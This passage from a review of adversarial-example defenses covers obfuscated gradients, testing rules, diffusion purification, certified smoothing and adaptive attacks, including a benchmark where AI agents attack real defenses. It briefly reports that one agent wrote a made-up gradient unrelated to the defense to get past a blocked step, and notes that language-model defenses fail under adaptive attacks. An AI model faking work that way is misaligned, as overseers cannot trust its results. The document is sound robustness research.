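| Fashion-MNIST | None | 10.2% | 36.5–51.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN | 87.9% | 47.9–58.6% |

Without a defense, the white-box attack is much stronger than the black-box attack, as it should be. With Defense-GAN, the attacker does better without access to the classifier or the defense. The other three classifiers show the same reversal on both datasets. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the low black-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to the large ε, which makes the pictures hard even for people to classify. But accuracy was nearly 88% in the white-box test, which used the same ε. A more likely explanation is that the white-box attack had poor gradients.

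Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to diagnose another ICLR defense, which scored 80% under a white-box attack but 67% on images transferred from another model. Samangouei and colleagues also described this pattern, writing that adversarial training tends to protect better against white-box attacks than black-box ones because of gradient masking.

The Carlini-Wagner results show the third sign. Samangouei and colleagues stated no limit on the size of the change, and they set the constant c to 100, which gives a lot of weight to fooling the classifier. Such an attack should eventually succeed on every image, yet classifier A kept 98.9% accuracy with Defense-GAN. The attack was probably badly tuned, because it left classifier A with 14% accuracy even without a defense. It ran for only 100 iterations and used a fixed c, whereas Carlini and Wagner's original method searches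 for a good value.

Samangouei and colleagues also offered ambiguous evidence that the long search protects against gradient attacks. Classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, but a longer search also reconstructs images better, which could account for the whole gain. The same increase in steps raised another classifier's accuracy under a black-box attack from 80% to 92%. That improvement can't be due to gradients being harder to compute, because the black-box attacker computes no gradients through the search.

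The signs in PixelDefend's CIFAR-10 results are less clear. Against the undefended ResNet at ε = 8, the iterative BIM was much stronger than the one-step FGSM, leaving 0% accuracy compared with 15%. With PixelDefend, both left 46%, so BIM's extra steps gave it no advantage. Accuracy under CW stayed at 78% whether ε was 2, 8 or 16. This looks like the fifth sign, but CW looks for the smallest change that works, so it may not need a larger budget. However, it stopped once it had fooled the undefended classifier, so the result is still weak evidence about the defended system.

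The network behind the 70% claim also masked its own gradients. Without PixelDefend, its accuracy under FGSM rose slightly as the budget grew, from 88% at ε = 2 to 91% at ε = 16, even though BIM reduced it to 7% at ε = 8 and 0% at ε = 16. The network had been trained on FGSM examples, and Uesato and colleagues noted that training against a one-step attack can cause a network to mask its gradients.

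### Seven of nine defenses

ICLR 2018 accepted 13 defense papers. Athalye and colleagues studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. If a team combined its method with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the method alone.

| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
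|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of bits | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
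| PixelDefend | Purifies with a PixelCNN | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Purifies with a GAN | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made for an earlier network | None found | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets and budgets differ. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients are forms of adversarial training, and their papers made modest claims. The cascade paper claimed only 16% because its tests included a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues had already run tests for all five warning signs.

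Training against a weak attack can also make a defense worse. The thermometer encoding paper combined the encoding with adversarial training, using an attack designed for the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy. Under Athalye and colleagues' attack, the combination scored 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak, so the network had not learned to resist stronger ones.

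### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues proposed a way to express how much a test misses. They defined the obscurity of a model with weights θ to an attack a as

obscurity(θ, a) = E[max ℓ(x′, y)] − E[ℓ(a(x), y)]

The first term is the average loss when the worst possible change within the budget turns each image x into x′. The second is the average loss under the attack the researchers ran. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, obscurity is the measured accuracy minus the true robust accuracy.

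Researchers usually can't compute the first term, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity. PixelDefend's drop from 75% to under 10% means that its obscurity to the transfer attack was at least 65 percentage points, and the competition-winning denoiser's was 75 points. Adversarial training showed almost no gap, since there were only 0.2% of images on which SPSA succeeded and an ordinary gradient attack failed. That is encouraging, but it can't show that the obscurity is zero, because a better attack might exist.

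The definition also gives testers a reason to ask, before running an attack, whether it would find adversarial examples if the model had them. The unrolled attack on PixelDefend would not have found them.

### Rules for testing a defense

Athalye and colleagues drew several rules from the nine cases. Researchers should state a precise threat model, covering the dataset, the type and size of change allowed, and what the attacker knows. At a minimum, the attacker should know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to submit images. The label "white-box" is not precise enough, as the difference between the PixelDefend and Defense-GAN papers shows. Researchers should also make a claim specific enough to test, such as 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full knowledge. Releasing code and a trained model makes testing much easier. When Athalye and colleagues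 wrote their paper, complete code was available for four of the nine defenses, but not for PixelDefend or Defense-GAN.

Making attacks slower does not make a model more robust, even if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The delay may deter some real attackers, but it is a poor basis for claiming robustness because a new attack can avoid it. BPDA avoided it when attacking PixelDefend by skipping the slow backward pass.

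Researchers should end an evaluation with an adaptive attack, designed after they have fixed every detail of the defense. Athalye and colleagues compared this to measuring a model on a test set. If the researchers then change the defense, they need a new attack. Attempting an adaptive attack is not enough, because Song and colleagues' attack on the unrolled purifier was adaptive in this sense and still missed the weakness. In the slides for their 2018 talk, Athalye and colleagues wrote that the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG", which requires a serious effort to break it. They advised against relying on FGSM alone and recommended running more than 100 iterations of gradient descent, perhaps more than 1,000. By the formula in their paper, Song and colleagues' BIM took 10 steps at ε = 8. Athalye and colleagues also recommended trying attacks that don't use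 gradients and plotting accuracy against distortion.

Finally, researchers who run several attacks should score each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose a test uses two attacks on four images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

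A real attacker can try both attacks on every image, so the robust accuracy is at most 25%, even though the stronger attack's average is 50%. Song and colleagues' "strongest attack" column reports the strongest single attack's average. With PixelDefend on the ordinary ResNet, FGSM and BIM each left 46% of images correctly classified, and the share classified correctly under both attacks could have been lower.

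Scoring this way needs care with randomized defenses, because repeated attempts give the attacker more opportunities to succeed by chance. For the two randomized defenses in their study, Athalye and colleagues also ran a stricter check that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell below 10% for one defense and to 0% for the other.

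In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and several other researchers, including Mądry and Goodfellow, expanded this advice into *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide with a checklist. Not all researchers followed it. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) complained about a defense that a leading security conference had just accepted.

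## Did later purification defenses and later evaluations do better?

After 2018, researchers kept purification but replaced the generative model, mostly with diffusion models, which produce images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best known of these defenses.

### How DiffPure works

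DiffPure begins by adding noise to every incoming image x:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the diffusion time t* rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise over dozens of small steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way. Finally, the classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. Enough noise makes them almost indistinguishable, but it does the same to images of different classes, such as cats and trucks, so the defender has to use a moderate amount (t* = 0.1 in the main CIFAR-10 test). The theorem doesn't show that the perturbation is gone at that level. It also doesn't cover how the diffusion model, itself a neural network, responds to whatever remains.

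DiffPure's claimed accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 40.93% on ImageNet at 4/255. The best comparable adversarially trained networks in the same tables scored 65.24% and 37.89%. The tests used 512 images per dataset because attacking DiffPure takes so much computation.

Unlike the PixelDefend team, Nie and colleagues based their main results on attacks against the purifier and classifier together. Ordinary backpropagation takes too much memory because it stores every denoising step, so they used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to reconstruct the intermediate images and compute the gradient. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver is accurate.

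In one of their own experiments, they removed the randomness from the denoising process. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defense stronger, but the drop could also mean that randomness had been obstructing the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports the second explanation. It tested diffusion purifiers without the protection that randomness gives them against an attacker, and concluded that they mostly evade attacks and do little to remove perturbations.

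### What stronger attacks found

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with gradients computed through a shortened purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which lets the shortened purifier fit in memory. They used its gradients to attack the full purifier, and DiffPure's accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients, which takes a lot of computation, and reported almost the same accuracy.

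BPDA, the 2018 attack that had broken PixelDefend, left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly. A researcher who tested a diffusion purifier only with BPDA would therefore have badly overestimated its robustness.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the code that earlier researchers had used to compute full gradients. In some cases a rounding problem made the backward pass query the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. Many attacks also averaged over too few random samples. The effect was visible in one earlier set of tests, where attacks with supposedly exact gradients left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy, more than the 32.81% left by BPDA's crude approximation.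 With corrected gradients, accuracy fell to 17.19%.

Those three figures use strict scoring, which matters a great deal for a randomized defense. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had argued that testing a single purification understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image again. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image in 20% of purifications. A single test will probably count the image as safe. If the attacker gets ten tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the wrong label wins less than 1% of the time.

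The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on the test. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than Nie and colleagues or Lee and Kim did, which, if anything, should help the defense.

| Test | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
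| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD, full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, any of ten wrong | 17.19% |

The 17.19% figure is probably too harsh for most uses. The attack made ten checks after each step and stopped at the first error, so it had many more than ten chances to succeed by chance. The majority-vote figure seems the fairest summary of what DiffPure can do, though majority voting requires ten purifications per image.

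That is well below the accuracy of adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.56% under AutoAttack and 69.97% under PGD. Putting purification in front of a similar adversarially trained network lowered accuracy from 69% to between 53% and 58%, whereas PixelDefend had not lowered accuracy in the equivalent test.

On ImageNet the comparison is closer. Lee and Kim's improved purifier scored 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network they tested, but they ran their attack for only 20 steps there instead of 200. When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with corrected gradients, it kept 29.69% accuracy with a majority vote. Nie and colleagues had listed 39.25% for an adversarially trained network of the same type. These adversarial training results all date from 2023 or earlier,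 so they may understate what the method can do now.

Purification still has one advantage in theory, because it doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance. Nie and colleagues tested attacks that bend an image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 4.8%, and DiffPure scored 55%. But the 55% was measured using adjoint gradients, so it is probably too high.

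Kassis and colleagues also built a different kind of attack, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It limits the changes using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Denoising removes these changes less easily than pixel-level noise, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. With an adversarially trained classifier, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0.78%, so this result doesn't favour adversarial training.

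Among later defenses, MimicDiffusion failed in the way that most closely resembles the failures of 2018. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing derivatives included, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote, and 2.73% when a single error among 128 purifications counted as a failure.

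*TARO* (2026) describes a purifier that stayed substantially more robust than DiffPure under the smooth-change attack, which reduced a DiffPure variant to 0.0%. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and the first tests of DiffPure and MimicDiffusion also looked good.

### Denoising with a proof

The strongest case for purification comes from a method whose robustness doesn't depend on the choice of attack. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a diffusion model with randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a provably robust one.

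1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Remove the noise with a single step of an off-the-shelf diffusion model.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.
4. Repeat with fresh noise many times, and return the most common label.

Suppose the correct label wins a share p of the votes on a clean image, with p above one half. If an attacker adds a change δ, the share is still at least

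Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct label therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the share to 61% at worst, and the guarantee runs out at a length of about 0.64.

This works because, when the attacker moves the image by much less than σ, the distributions of noisy copies of the clean and attacked images largely overlap, so the votes can't change much. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier or the denoiser and doesn't involve gradients. It covers every change within the radius, including changes made by attacks not yet invented. The only qualification is that the defender has to estimate p from a finite sample, so there is a small chance, fixed in advance, that a certificate is wrong.

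On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best, and 54.3% at a budget of 1.0. On CIFAR-10 they reached 65.5% at 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Apart from a small sampling risk, these figures are lower bounds on accuracy under any attack within the budget. Lee and Kim listed adversarially trained networks at about 79% under AutoAttack for the same CIFAR-10 budget, but a better attack could lower that number.

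The budgets are small, however. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a certificate at 0.5 doesn't cover the standard ℓ∞ attack. An ImageNet image in these tests has about 150,000 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift all of them by only a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Kassis and colleagues object that changes can exceed the certified radius and still be invisible, and that certification is too slow for practical use. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at the speed they reported.

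The proof also doesn't support the original theory of purification. The diffusion model here removes noise that the defender added, so that an ordinary classifier can recognize the picture. The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, and would hold even if adversarial images lay within the distribution of natural ones. A better denoiser raises p. Carlini and colleagues found that one denoising step gave better accuracy than the usual random multi-step process, which tends to add realistic details that were not in the original.

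### Did the rules for testing help?

The advice from 2018 led more researchers to test defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen defenses they chose from leading machine learning conferences, even though almost all of these defenses had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defenses fail. The teams behind twelve of the defenses accepted that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

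The original tests were called adaptive, but their attacks were often poorly matched to the defense. Some teams reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to their own. Others left part of the system out of the attack. In seven of the thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues drew the lesson that an attack should target something close to the full defense. Many attacks also used a loss function that didn't measure whether the attack had succeeded. If the loss can be highest on an image that the defense still labels correctly, even a perfect optimizer may fail to find an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

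One of the thirteen defenses, published two years after the work on obfuscated gradients, was designed to hide its gradients. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could then switch many units on or off, which made the gradient useless.

The conference paper that Carlini criticized in 2024 had more basic problems. It claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square, so no classifier can do better than about 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), because the evaluation code mistakenly applied BPDA to a step that didn't need it. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, a one-line change, accuracy fell to 0%. The defense's developers responded by adding a component that rounded values, but this time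 the code didn't use BPDA where it was needed. Another one-line change broke that version, and a third version failed the same way.

In October 2025, researchers found that defenses for language models, like those for image classifiers, tend to fail when attackers adapt to them.

The rules have worked better where researchers built them into standard tools. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) deals with attackers who may change only a few pixels but can give them any value. Two networks trained against a particular gradient attack kept 75% and 80.5% accuracy under the stronger version of that attack, but 35% and 61% under random search, which uses no gradients. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one was among the warning signs of 2018. Here researchers did not have to spot the sign themselves, because the standard test for this kind of attack already runs both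 methods and counts an image as broken if either succeeds.

The standard test still slightly overestimated the second network's robustness. The same paper introduced an attack that uses gradients to suggest changes but keeps only those that lower the classifier's margin. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 58%, about three points below the standard test. When the researchers let it keep every suggested change, accuracy was 87%, so nearly all of its strength against that network came from checking each change against the real output.

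### Can the attacks be automated?

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run, but Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. Five years later, Tramèr helped test whether language models could carry out such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 real defenses, plus 24 simplified versions from a course on the subject. A defense counted as broken if an agent cut its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

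The best agent on the real defenses, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and found a useful one-step attack for 13. One agent got past a step with no gradient by writing a made-up gradient unrelated to the defense. The agent never found the right fix when a defense had obfuscated gradients that pointed in unhelpful directions. Old software was another obstacle, as no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The simplified defenses were much easier, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24.

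These results don't directly contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who argued that no single attack recipe works on every defense. An agent that reads the code and revises its attack is doing what they said a human expert has to do. In early 2025, agents could do this for about a fifth of real defenses, at a few dollars or less per defense. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the benchmark's original scores are a poor guide to what agents can break today.
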